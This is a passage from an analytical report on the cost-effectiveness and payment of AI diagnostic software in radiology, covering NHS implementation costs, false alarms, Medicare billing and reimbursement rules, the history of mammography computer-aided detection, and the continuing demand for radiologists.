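The health gains also look small for the number of deaths avoided. One reader with software prevents 39 cancer deaths per 100,000 women but adds only 19 QALYs, about half a QALY per death. Discounting lowers the figure because many of the deaths are decades away, and the model subtracts QALYs for false alarms, but half a QALY still seems low.

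### What the reviews found

Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, searched six databases up to April 2025 and found 117 economic evaluations of AI across all of medicine. Most reported that the AI saved money or was cost-effective, but only 28% included the cost of putting it into use, and 57% included the cost of running it.

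*A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, found 17 studies of cancer screening and diagnosis up to December 2024. The main results again tended to favour AI, but they did not always hold when researchers varied their assumptions. The studies did not adequately address implementation, differences between patient populations or changes in the software's performance over time.

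*The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology*, by Gregory, Zanca and colleagues, found 24 economic models published between January 2014 and March 2025. Only a third scored above 70 out of 100 on a checklist for reporting such studies. Gregory later presented a review of 31 studies at a Royal College of Radiologists conference, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*. Nearly all the studies found the AI software cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it, and only one tracked long-term outcomes.

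The radiologist Isabel Molwitz and her colleagues screened 1,879 AI studies spanning nearly 15 years, and only about 1% quantified economic outcomes. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* reports her conclusion that there is "no universal AI dividend", because the software's value depends on where and how a hospital uses it.

Van Kessel (2026), in *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, found 98 evaluations from across all of healthcare, of which 36% clearly favoured the AI. This share is probably lower than in the other reviews because van Kessel ranked each result by cost and health together. An option that improves health but costs more doesn't count as clearly favourable, even if its ICER is below the threshold.

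The five reviews agree that the results are mostly encouraging and that the methods are often poor. But the reviews cover similar years and must include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than five separate sets of evidence would provide.

Of the 51 high-quality studies in van Kessel's figures, 44% clearly favoured AI, compared with roughly 28% of the rest, so poor methods don't seem to explain the favourable results. However, even a carefully conducted study can rely on accuracy figures from a laboratory. Godoy Junior and colleagues found that 63% of the studies evaluated tools at level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness, with little testing in real clinics. Laboratory figures can overstate clinical accuracy, as with the eye screening system IDx-DR, whose sensitivity was 97% in the laboratory and 87% in its clinical trial.

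Van Kessel also judged that the evidence cannot yet support claims that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in American healthcare and €212 billion in Europe. That seems right, because a saving from one eye screening programme is weak evidence of savings in the rest of medicine, and researchers tend to study the uses they expect to succeed.

Gregory suggests measuring the cost per correct diagnosis instead of the cost per QALY, because researchers could then report results without following patients for years. In the invented example, spending €30 per person yields one extra early diagnosis per 4,000 people, or €120,000 per diagnosis. This measure is useful for comparing two products that detect the same disease. It doesn't show whether €120,000 is a good price, and it counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success.

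### Licences, integration and training

The licence is the easiest cost to count. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts it at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year for one application, excluding deployment. Because the cost per scan falls with volume, an evaluation based on a large hospital would understate the cost per scan at a small clinic. Molwitz recommends fixed-price contracts over paying per use, which mainly suits busy departments.

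Introducing and overseeing the software can cost more than the licence. In the NHS breast screening model, the licence costs £2.02 per mammogram, while the IT, governance and staff time for this work cost £3.89. An evaluation that included only the licence would leave out about two-thirds of these costs. Both figures are uncertain, because the licence fee is for a different product from the one in the Swedish study and the other costs come from an NHS pilot.

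Connecting software to hospital systems is expensive when each project does it separately. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* puts the IT cost of giving AI access to images at up to £3.5 million per research study. For the 660,000 women planned for the EDITH trial, £3.5 million would be about £5 each, more than twice the licence fee in the NHS model. The government is building a shared platform to avoid paying this cost for every study.

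The fullest record of what adoption involves comes from a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. The programme averaged about £318,000 per trust. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs and who paid for them. Several had no budget. Trusts had to release clinicians from normal duties for training without extra money, and existing staff did the safety and governance work. Accounts of the software's cost leave out some of this work, though it took time away from patients.

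Contracting for the programme also took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software. Tanner reports in *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (2025) that 23 were still not using it 18 months after contracting should have finished. Evaluators who assume that benefits start on the first day will miss the cost of such delays. If a hospital pays for a two-year licence and needs ten months to get the software working, each month of use costs 71% more than if the software had worked from the start.

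A later phase of the same evaluation had more encouraging results. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers, the health economist Kevin Herbert says that overall costs were lower than just before the software arrived and that health improved, though the QALY gain was negligible. He calls the cost of implementation quite modest for a radiology department, but says the records had notable gaps because the researchers collected the data afterwards.

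The lower costs are hard to attribute to the software. Ramsay and colleagues found that some hospitals were reorganising their reporting at the same time, and that some of these changes were reducing backlogs before the AI was in use. Comparing costs with the previous period credits the software with any such improvement. In June 2026 the government nevertheless announced another £20 million to extend chest X-ray software to every trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026).

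### Monitoring after purchase

Software can become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanners or starts seeing different patients, so someone has to keep checking it. The Nuffield Trust interview describes many hospitals as poorly equipped to do this. A supplier can also go out of business. One in the programme went bankrupt, and the trust that used its software had to stop using it.

Checking for missed disease is expensive when the disease is rare. Suppose software clears mammograms without a radiologist, and 1 in 1,000 of the cleared images shows a cancer. If a fault doubles that rate, a radiologist who checks 1,000 of the images would expect to find two cancers instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking 20,000 would probably reveal the fault, because the radiologist would expect to find about 40 cancers instead of 20, but at $12 a read it would cost $240,000.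 A clinic could instead wait for cancer registry data, which costs much less but may take years to reveal a fault.

### Alarms, follow-up and incidental findings

Software also creates work when it disagrees with the radiologist. In the English lung cancer trial, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 chest X-rays, or 30% of the total. Woznitza and colleagues had experts review 26,505 of these:

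| Experts' conclusion | X-rays | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to act on | 21,511 | 81% |
| Suspected cancer, or a nodule that needed a CT scan | 1,283 | 5% |
| Another finding that needed attention | 3,711 | 14% |

In ordinary use, the radiologist settles most disagreements while writing the report. If each took 30 seconds, they would add about two and a half hours of work for every 1,000 X-rays, four-fifths of it on images that needed no action. Incidental findings, which are unrelated to the suspected cancer, outnumbered the suspected cancers and nodules by nearly three to one. Most were for the patient's GP to deal with. Some of those patients will have benefited, but each also needed an appointment and perhaps more tests.

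False alarms can cost more than the software. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of studies of lung CT scans, found that radiologists using software detected more of the nodules that needed action, by 5 to 13 percentage points in two studies, but their specificity fell by 3 to 6 points. A 6-point fall would send 60 more people for follow-up out of every 1,000 without such a nodule. If follow-up costs €200, that adds €12 per person, the same amount that raised the ICER from €30,000 to €42,000 in the invented example.

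False alarms also affect health. If each of those 60 people lost 0.002 QALYs (about 18 hours of full health) to worry, the software's average gain would fall from 0.001 to 0.00088 QALYs. The ICER would rise again, to about €47,700. Hill and Roadevin include this kind of loss in their model.

*Cost effectiveness of radiologist reading of chest CT scans* models the use of software that helps British radiologists find and measure lung nodules in three groups of patients. Reading with the software was cheaper and better for health in people being screened, but worse on both counts in people with symptoms. When a nodule turned up on a scan done for another reason, reading without the software cost slightly more but gained enough health to be worthwhile, at about £1,000 per QALY. Which option came out better depended on how many people with harmless findings had repeat scans. The researchers had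 little good evidence for their inputs and advise caution, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a result from screening applies to its other patients.

Evaluations can leave out benefits as well as costs. Some software is used specifically to look for incidental findings, such as weak bones or heart risk on existing CT scans. Molwitz counts this among the uses with the clearest economic benefit. Most evaluations also cover only one use, but a hospital can spread the cost of a software platform over several, such as finding lung cancer and fractures.

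### Time saved and money saved

Most of the saving in the NHS breast screening model comes from readers' time, which is priced at £25.11 per read. That looks high. At the model's average radiologist salary of £113,962, £25.11 pays for about 22 minutes if a radiologist works 1,650 hours a year. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists spent about a minute on each mammogram. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one also reflects workload and the time spent settling disagreements, but the gap is large. If a read cost £5, the software, at £5.91, would cost more than the human read it replaced.

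The health service may not spend less even if a study gets the price per read right. Hill and Roadevin estimate that using software alone could save the NHS about £26 million a year, or 13% of what it spends on breast screening. But British clinics are short of readers, so they might use the freed time to fill gaps in the rota. That would be valuable, but it would reduce spending only if the clinics had been paying someone else to fill those gaps.

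Many hospitals pay outsiders to read scans. The NHS spent £276 million on outsourced reading, extra paid sessions and temporary doctors in one year, according to a 2023 workforce survey that Bramley and colleagues cite. A hospital can cut this spending much more easily than the salaries of permanent staff.

Suppose software costs a hospital £20,000 a year and saves 20 seconds on each of 36,000 X-rays, or 200 hours in total. The hospital also pays an outside company £4 for each X-ray it can't read itself, and its own staff take two minutes to read one. The value of the 200 hours depends on what the hospital does with them.

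| Use of the 200 hours | Money saved | After paying for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses them | £0 | −£20,000 |
| The hospital pays for 200 fewer hours of staff time, at £70 an hour | £14,000 | −£6,000 |
| Staff read 6,000 X-rays that used to go to the outside company | £24,000 | +£4,000 |

The first outcome is quite likely when time is saved 20 seconds at a time. A radiologist can't read another brain scan in the gap between two X-rays, although the gaps may add up to a few more reads over a shift. An evaluation that values every saved second at the radiologist's hourly pay would report a saving of £14,000 in all three cases.

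The hospital could also use the time to shorten its own waiting list. This would save no money, and its value would depend on any improvement in patients' health, which an evaluator should count in QALYs. Also counting the same hours as a saving in pay would be double counting. In the English lung cancer trial, the faster reports did not lead to significantly earlier diagnosis, and Woznitza and colleagues call the cost of that feature considerable and avoidable.

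Diagnostic software does not always save reading time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software for finding lung nodules on CT scans, found no significant change in reading time, whether radiologists saw the software's marks from the start or only after their own read. The software did improve sensitivity, so any economic case for this use has to come from better health.

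Few hospitals can check a supplier's claim that its software saves time. Ramsay and colleagues found that the trusts' imaging systems recorded when a radiologist finished a report but not when they started it, so the average reading times the trusts supplied came from staff surveys. To measure the time saved, a hospital has to start timing its reads before it installs the software.

Anna Barnes, who has spent six years evaluating health technology across the UK, told the same conference as Gregory that "you have to know how much you cost now". She said that a company's case to NICE counts benefits anywhere in the health system, whereas a hospital's finance director needs to know whose budget each cost and saving falls in. Software that prevents late-stage cancer may be good value for the NHS, but the radiology department still has to pay for the licence.

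## Who pays for the software

Whether a hospital gains from buying diagnostic software depends partly on how its health system pays for reads and tests.

An American scan usually has two fees, a professional fee for the radiologist's read and a technical fee for the scanner and the staff who run it. A practice that provides both services can bill for them together, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026). When separate organizations provide them, a hospital may pay for software that saves time for an independent group of radiologists.

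| Who pays for the software | Who gains from a saved minute | Who pays for an added test |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, through a fee per use | The radiologist's practice, until the insurer lowers the fee for the read | The insurer and the patient |
| Hospital, out of a bundled payment | The hospital if it employs the radiologist, otherwise the radiologist's practice | The hospital during the stay, the insurer and the patient afterwards |
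| Health service, out of a fixed national budget | The hospital if it can buy fewer outside reads, otherwise patients on the waiting list | The health service, so other patients may wait longer |
| Patient, through a charge | The clinic | The insurer and the patient |

A software company that charges per use earns money from every extra use, but one that sells a flat yearly licence earns nothing more until it negotiates the next contract.

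### A fee for each use

Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $15 each time it uses software on a mammogram, and the clinic pays $50,000 a year for the licence. With 10,000 mammograms a year, the clinic collects $150,000 and keeps $100,000, even if the software saves no time and finds no extra cancers. If it also saves a minute per mammogram, the clinic gains radiologists' time worth another $30,000 at $180 an hour.

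If the software sends 100 more women for $500 tests, the tests cost $50,000. The insurer pays most of this and patients pay the rest, while the clinic may earn money by doing the tests. Patients' share of the cost of outpatient imaging in the United States can be large. When Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, proposed lower rates for some scans at hospitals' off-site departments, it expected to save $190 million and to save patients $70 million, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026).

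When software saves radiologists time, insurers can capture some of the savings by lowering the fee for the read. Medicare assigns each service a number of points for the doctor's work and multiplies the points by a dollar amount. For most doctors, the proposed amount for 2027 is $32.84. The proposed value for a CT scan of the arm without contrast dye is 1.00 point, so Medicare would pay $32.84 for the radiologist's work.

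In 2026 Medicare cut the work values of most services by 2.5%, on the grounds that doctors get more efficient, and it plans to repeat the cut every three years. Four such cuts by 2035 would add up to almost 10%. On the arm scan, a 2.5% cut is 82 cents. A practice loses that amount whether or not its radiologists use software, but it gains $3 per scan if it saves a minute on each one.

Medicare can also lower the value of a service when doctors report in surveys that they spend less time on it. The American College of Radiology reports that, for 2027, Medicare proposed cutting the work value of a treatment for varicose veins from 2.93 to 2.62, because the procedure had become quicker and there was no evidence that it had become harder. If software cut reading times enough for radiologists to report the change in similar surveys, their fees could fall in the same way. Taxpayers would not necessarily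 benefit, because Medicare's physician fee schedule has to be budget-neutral, so a cut in some doctors' fees mostly raises what other doctors earn.

### What happened with older mammography software

The United States has already tried paying a fee per use for breast screening software. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check, as many products do today, but it used older methods. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using such software on about 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

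The two best-known studies of how computer-aided detection affected ordinary clinics came out after the software had started to spread. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

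| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, before the software | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| Fenton, after | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman, without the software | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Lehman, with it | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

In the seven clinics that Fenton and colleagues followed, the software added about 30 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found could have been due to chance. At $500 per false alarm, the extra tests would cost about $15 per woman, roughly as much as Medicare paid for the software.

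Lehman and colleagues found no such rise in false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore the software's incorrect marks. The study also found no benefit from the software. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with it and some without had lower sensitivity when they used it. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the software cost more than $400 million a year nationally. Separate billing ended in 2017, when new codes made the software part of the payment for the mammogram.

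Neither study randomised women, and Fenton and colleagues studied some clinics while their radiologists were still getting used to the software. But both studies were large and found no gain in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a substantial benefit.

The finding about accuracy applies only weakly to deep learning. In the randomised MASAI trial, radiologists using a modern program found 29% more cancers with no loss of specificity. The older software never came close to that in these studies. But American clinics have more reason for caution than Swedish ones, because most have only one reader per mammogram and the program in MASAI replaced a second reader.

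The lesson about payment carries over much better. Medicare started paying for the software before anyone had shown that it helped in ordinary clinics, and kept paying for ten years after the first large study suggested that it didn't. Clinics earned the fee whether or not the software worked, so they had little reason to find out, and a better algorithm does not change that incentive.

### Bundled payments and temporary add-ons

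Medicare pays hospitals differently for patients who stay overnight, giving them a single payment for the whole case based mainly on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is (*FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, 2026). The hospital pays for both software and extra scans out of that amount, so it has a reason to avoid software that raises many false alarms.

The incentive is incomplete because radiologists bill Medicare separately for their reads, even when the patient is in hospital. If the hospital doesn't employ its radiologists, it pays for the software but they gain the minute it saves. The hospital also doesn't pay for tests done after the patient goes home. If the software finds a small lung nodule during a hospital stay, the insurer and the patient may then pay for years of repeat scans.

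Medicare makes temporary add-on payments so that bundled payments don't discourage hospitals from using expensive new technology. In August 2026 Aidoc announced that Medicare had approved these payments for its software that checks body CT scans for a range of urgent problems, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The maximum payment is $137.53 per case for the year starting in October 2026, the American College of Radiology reports.

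Medicare's add-on payment is the lesser of 65% of the technology's cost and 65% of the amount by which the cost of the whole case exceeds the bundled payment. The maximum add-on of $137.53 implies that the software costs about $212 per case. A hospital that treats the patient for less than the bundled payment gets no add-on.

Saved reading time can't justify a price like that. If a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a body CT, the read costs $30. Langlotz assumes that triage saves 1% of reading time, which would be worth 30 cents. The payment is worthwhile only if faster warnings help patients or shorten their stay. The Yale study of lung-clot triage found no reduction in length of stay, although Aidoc's product checks for many more problems than lung clots.

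Medicare will soon require every applicant to demonstrate a substantial clinical improvement. Until now, a product that had come through the FDA's route for breakthrough devices could qualify by showing only that it was costly, because Medicare accepted the FDA's decision in place of proof that the product was new and substantially improved care (California Hospital Association, 2026). Several report-drafting products now hold the breakthrough designation. Medicare is ending this exemption starting with applications for the 2028 financial year, which begins in October 2027. Few imaging companies appear ready to meet the requirement, since Lunde found hardly any AI devices with a study of patient outcomes.

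### The code for autonomous eye screening

Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code, 92229, for retinal photographs that software reads without a specialist. The case for a separate fee is clear because nobody else charges for the read. Medicare pays roughly $40 a test in a doctor's office, which covers the equipment, staff and software but includes nothing for a doctor's work.

Whether the code saves money depends on what patients would have done without it. IDx-DR flagged about 291 patients per 1,000 in its trial. This example uses a price of $40 for each software test and an invented price of $120 for each specialist visit, and it leaves out unreadable photographs.

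| Cost for 1,000 patients | Software tests | Specialist visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have seen a specialist, no software | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| None would have seen a specialist, no software | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All screened by software | $40,000 | $34,900 | $74,900 |

If the software replaces specialist visits, the insurer saves about $45,000. If it reaches people who would have gone unscreened, the insurer spends about $75,000 more, which may be well worth it because some of those patients would otherwise have lost their sight. An insurer that considered only spending would prefer to use the software for patients who already had care.

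### Medicare's "Software as a Medical Service"

Medicare has struggled to price software in general. Its physician fee schedule usually treats software as part of the cost of running a practice, like equipment and supplies, as the law firm WSGR explains. That works reasonably well for a scanner, which wears out and can examine only a limited number of people a day. Software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing for each additional use, so there is no obvious cost per use for Medicare to reimburse.

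Medicare has been more willing to pay for software that measures something new than for software that helps with an existing task. The radiologist Lauren Nicola says that software that produces measurements has made progress in getting reimbursed for hospital outpatients (*Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). She also says that Medicare is reluctant to pay for software that helps find lung nodules, partly because existing billing codes may already cover finding them (*Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This reluctance seems right, because the radiologist's fee for reading a chest CT already covers looking for nodules, and a second fee for help with that would repeat the mistake Medicare made with mammograms.

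In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed its first standard way of paying for such software in outpatient departments. It called the category "Software as a Medical Service". The main terms, from Becker's, in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, and from Ropes & Gray, were:

- 36 billing codes would join the category. They include AI analysis of retinal photographs, estimates of blood flow in the heart from CT scans, and fracture risk scores.
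- 21 of these codes would move from ordinary payment groups to groups for new technology, at close to their 2026 rates.
- A new label, "O1", would mark the software for separate payment. It would also let CMS track the claims, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*.
- 10 codes for software that analyses existing laboratory data would move from the laboratory fee schedule to the outpatient system.

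The last change would shift costs to patients. Under Medicare, patients pay nothing for most laboratory tests but usually pay 20% of the cost of an outpatient service. If an analysis costs $500, a patient without extra insurance could owe $100 for a test that used to be free.

CMS also worried about companies that charge hospitals "per click". If Medicare bases its rate on what hospitals pay for the software, a company can raise its price and expect the rate to follow. Keeping rates near their 2026 level limits this for a while but also preserves any overpayment in those rates. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) called the proposal a "holding pen" because CMS had not yet worked out a long-term method.

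CMS asked for comments on whether to pay full price or a discounted price for software that a hospital bills alongside other procedures. The choice matters for imaging because the software nearly always comes with a scan. A full fee on top of every scan gives a hospital the strongest reason to use the software on every patient.

CMS issued its final outpatient rule in early November. Halleman (2026), in *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027*, reports big cuts to drug payments and lower rates for some care at hospital sites. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that CMS softened the policies hospitals opposed but kept most of them. The drug payment cuts and lower site rates leave hospitals with less spare money for software that earns no fee.

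Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a November payment rule, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). Officials are still working out how to value some AI services. Bettelheim gives no rates or list of codes, so the terms above are those CMS proposed in July, and the final ones may differ.

### A fixed budget in England

In England, women pay nothing for breast screening and hospitals don't earn a fee for using software on a mammogram. Most NHS radiologists earn a salary, so software that saves them time doesn't raise their pay, and it may lower the pay of those who earn extra for additional reading sessions. Private companies that read scans for the NHS also lose income if hospitals need them less.

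No one pays separately for the extra tests that the software generates. They use scanner time and staff that the NHS has already budgeted for, and they make other patients wait longer. The price of the software does not reflect either effect. Suppose a hospital can do 100 CT scans a week and receives 100 requests a week, then installs software that generates 5 more. The queue grows by 5 scans a week. After 20 weeks it is 100 scans longer, and everyone waits an extra week.

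A fixed budget discourages useless software better than a fee per use does, because a hospital has to give up something else to buy the software. It can also discourage useful software. If a hospital buys a program that finds cancers earlier, the savings may go to a cancer centre elsewhere or arrive ten years later. Central government has tried to solve this by paying for chest-imaging software itself, although hospitals still had to fund some of the staff time from their existing budgets.

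### Charging the patient

Some American clinics charge women directly for the software used in breast screening. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has offered an AI review of a screening mammogram for $40, and insurance usually doesn't cover the fee. RadNet also owns DeepHealth, which makes the software, so it collects both the clinic's share of the fee and the vendor's.

At the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 meeting, researchers reported on 747,604 women at ten practices with a programme of this kind. Of these women, 36% chose to pay. Radiologists found cancer 43% more often in the women who paid than in those who didn't. The researchers attributed 21 percentage points of that 43% to the software and the other 22 to higher-risk women being more likely to pay. The study came from DeepHealth and its partners. It didn't randomise women, so the split between the two causes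 is an estimate.

The women who paid were therefore not typical of those who attend screening. A woman whose mother had breast cancer would understandably be more willing to pay $40. Much less is known about how acceptance varies with income, but any charge will put off some women who would benefit.

RadNet's $40 price is also a lot more than the software needs to cost. In the NHS model, the licence and the local costs of running it came to £5.91 per mammogram, or about $8. If the software finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the women would pay a total of $40,000 for that detection at RadNet's price, or about $8,000 at the cost in the NHS model. A woman at a clinic has no practical way to bargain or to tell whether the software is any good.

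The charge also leaves other people paying part of the cost of using the software. Women who paid in the American study were 21% more likely to be recalled for further tests, although their higher risk may explain part of this. If the software itself leads to ten more recalls per 1,000 women, at $500 each, it adds $5,000 in tests. Insurers pay most of that and recover it through everyone's premiums, including those of women who declined the software.

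### Whether insurers should pay separately

Companies that make medical devices want insurers to pay for AI as a separate service. Their trade association, AdvaMed, called for a formal payment pathway in *Final CMS Hospital Outpatient Payment Rule Contains Significant Improvement for Patient Access*, a statement about the 2025 rules. The companies stand to gain, but their argument has some force, because a hospital will not buy software that prevents strokes or blindness if it pays the whole cost and an insurer gets the whole saving. Bettelheim reports that, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, narrow payment rules have held back some promising tools and led health systems to favour AI for administrative work, where the financial return is more reliable.

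The argument against a fee for software is that it rewards use, whether or not the use helps anyone. Medicare could also end up paying twice for the same work. Bettelheim points out that it could go on paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. Suppose Medicare pays $32.84 for a radiologist's work on a scan and adds $10 for software that does half of that work, for a total of $42.84. If the software didn't benefit patients, Medicare would have to cut the radiologist's fee by $10, or about 30%, to break even, but its regular efficiency cut takes off only 82 cents.

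A separate fee is easiest to justify when the software does something nobody already charges for and there is evidence that patients benefit. Autonomous eye screening comes closest to meeting both conditions. The case is much weaker for software that helps a radiologist with work she already charges for, because if it really saves her time, her practice has a reason to buy it anyway. In both cases, a temporary fee that ends unless the company produces evidence would be safer than an open-ended one, such as the fee Medicare paid for mammography software.

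To avoid this problem, CMS proposed in a November 2026 roadmap to tie payments for AI in screening, prevention and chronic disease care to outcomes. This could work well for something like blood pressure, which a clinic can measure in every patient within months. It would be much harder for image reading, where the outcomes that matter are rare and appear late. Even MASAI was too small to confirm a fall in interval cancers, and a single clinic screens far fewer women. An insurer would probably have to pay for something it can count sooner, such as cancers found, but it would then also pay more for software that finds more harmless cancers.

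## What has happened to the demand for radiologists

As of 2026, American hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. Software that does part of a radiologist's work could have reduced this demand, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, predicted something close to this in 2016. The shortage is good evidence that software has not replaced radiologists so far, but much weaker evidence about whether it could.

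### Hinton's prediction

Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, quotes Hinton's prediction, in which he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now", Hinton said, because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He allowed that it might take ten years, but added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

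The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's forecast about software from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks would be able to do, but the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on patients, laws and hospital budgets, which were outside his field.

Hinton partly withdrew the prediction in May 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most medical images together.

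Hinton's forecast about software has held up much better than his advice. Knowable Magazine credits him with correctly predicting that software would match or exceed doctors' performance. That is fair for some narrow tasks but too generous for radiology as a whole, since in late 2025 the best general-purpose model was still far behind board-certified radiologists on difficult cases.

American programmes were training very roughly 1,200 radiologists a year, and training takes at least five years. If they had followed the advice and stopped admitting people in 2016, the country would by now be missing about five years of graduates, or about 6,000 radiologists, which is nearly one in six of those in practice.

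### The American figures

A Yale team counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population also grew, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only slightly, from 11.1 to 11.5. Training places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025.

Official job counts are lower and noisier. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey found 31,960 radiologist jobs in May 2023, and the bureau's *Physicians and Surgeons* gives 28,700 for 2025, which is 10% lower. These figures are a poor guide to whether employment has changed in the past two years, because they come from different series and sampling error alone gives the 2023 figure a range of about 28,700 to 35,200.

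Radiologists' pay has gone up. The BLS gives a median of $420,860 in May 2025, compared with $275,930 for all physicians and surgeons. Surveys of doctors produce higher numbers. The doctors' network Doximity reported an average of $610,000 for radiologists in 2026, up 6.6% in a year when pay across all specialties rose 2%, according to RT Medical. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was only about a tenth.

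Some of that increase pays for extra work. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of 46 million exams and nearly 1,600 radiologists. The busiest quarter of radiologists read about 31% more studies than in 2018, but they also worked nearly 20% more shifts, so the number of studies they read per shift rose by only about 9% in seven years.

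Hospitals are struggling to fill radiology jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The total is about one advertisement for every five practising radiologists, although it comes from a recruitment company and may count some jobs twice. In a 2023 survey, 69% of radiologists said their organisation was understaffed, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

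Patients are also waiting longer for results. Report turnaround times for Medicare patients rose 177% between 2014 and 2024, and nearly all of the increase came after 2021, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. If software had made radiologists plentiful, turnaround times should have fallen.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 29,600 radiologist jobs in 2035, a rise of 3%, about the average for all occupations. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN story on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives 5% and presents radiology as growing faster than other work. The 5% figure appears to be the bureau's projection for technologists, who operate the scanners and are counted separately.

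The official projection is not good evidence that AI will spare radiologists, because it assumes that technology will progress much as it has in the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are unlikely to work if progress is much faster. A longer projection has a similar limitation. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* describes research projecting that the number of radiologists will grow by nearly 26% by 2055 and the use of imaging by 17% to 27%. The inputs to that projection include population growth, ageing and the rate at which radiologists leave the profession.

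### Five explanations

At least five things could explain why radiologists are still in demand. They can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what happens as software improves.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Reading is only part of the job | Radiologists spend more time on other work, and those who only read images lose work first |
| Faster, cheaper reads lead to more scans | Scan numbers rise most where reading has sped up most |
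| Law and insurance require a doctor's signature | Employment holds up until the rules change, then may fall quickly |
| Training places limit supply | Vacancies and pay fall before employment does |
| Software has saved little time | Reads per shift stay almost flat until better products arrive |

The share of radiologists' time spent reading images is uncertain. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images, while Langlotz estimated that performing and interpreting examinations took about two-thirds. If software halved reading time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's week by the lower figure and up to 33% by the higher. Both figures are averages, and some radiologists do little except read. Those who read scans from home have fewer other tasks to do if software takes over some of their reading. Nearly half of the jobs at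 radiology groups owned by private equity require no physical presence, compared with 12.8% at hospital systems, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*.

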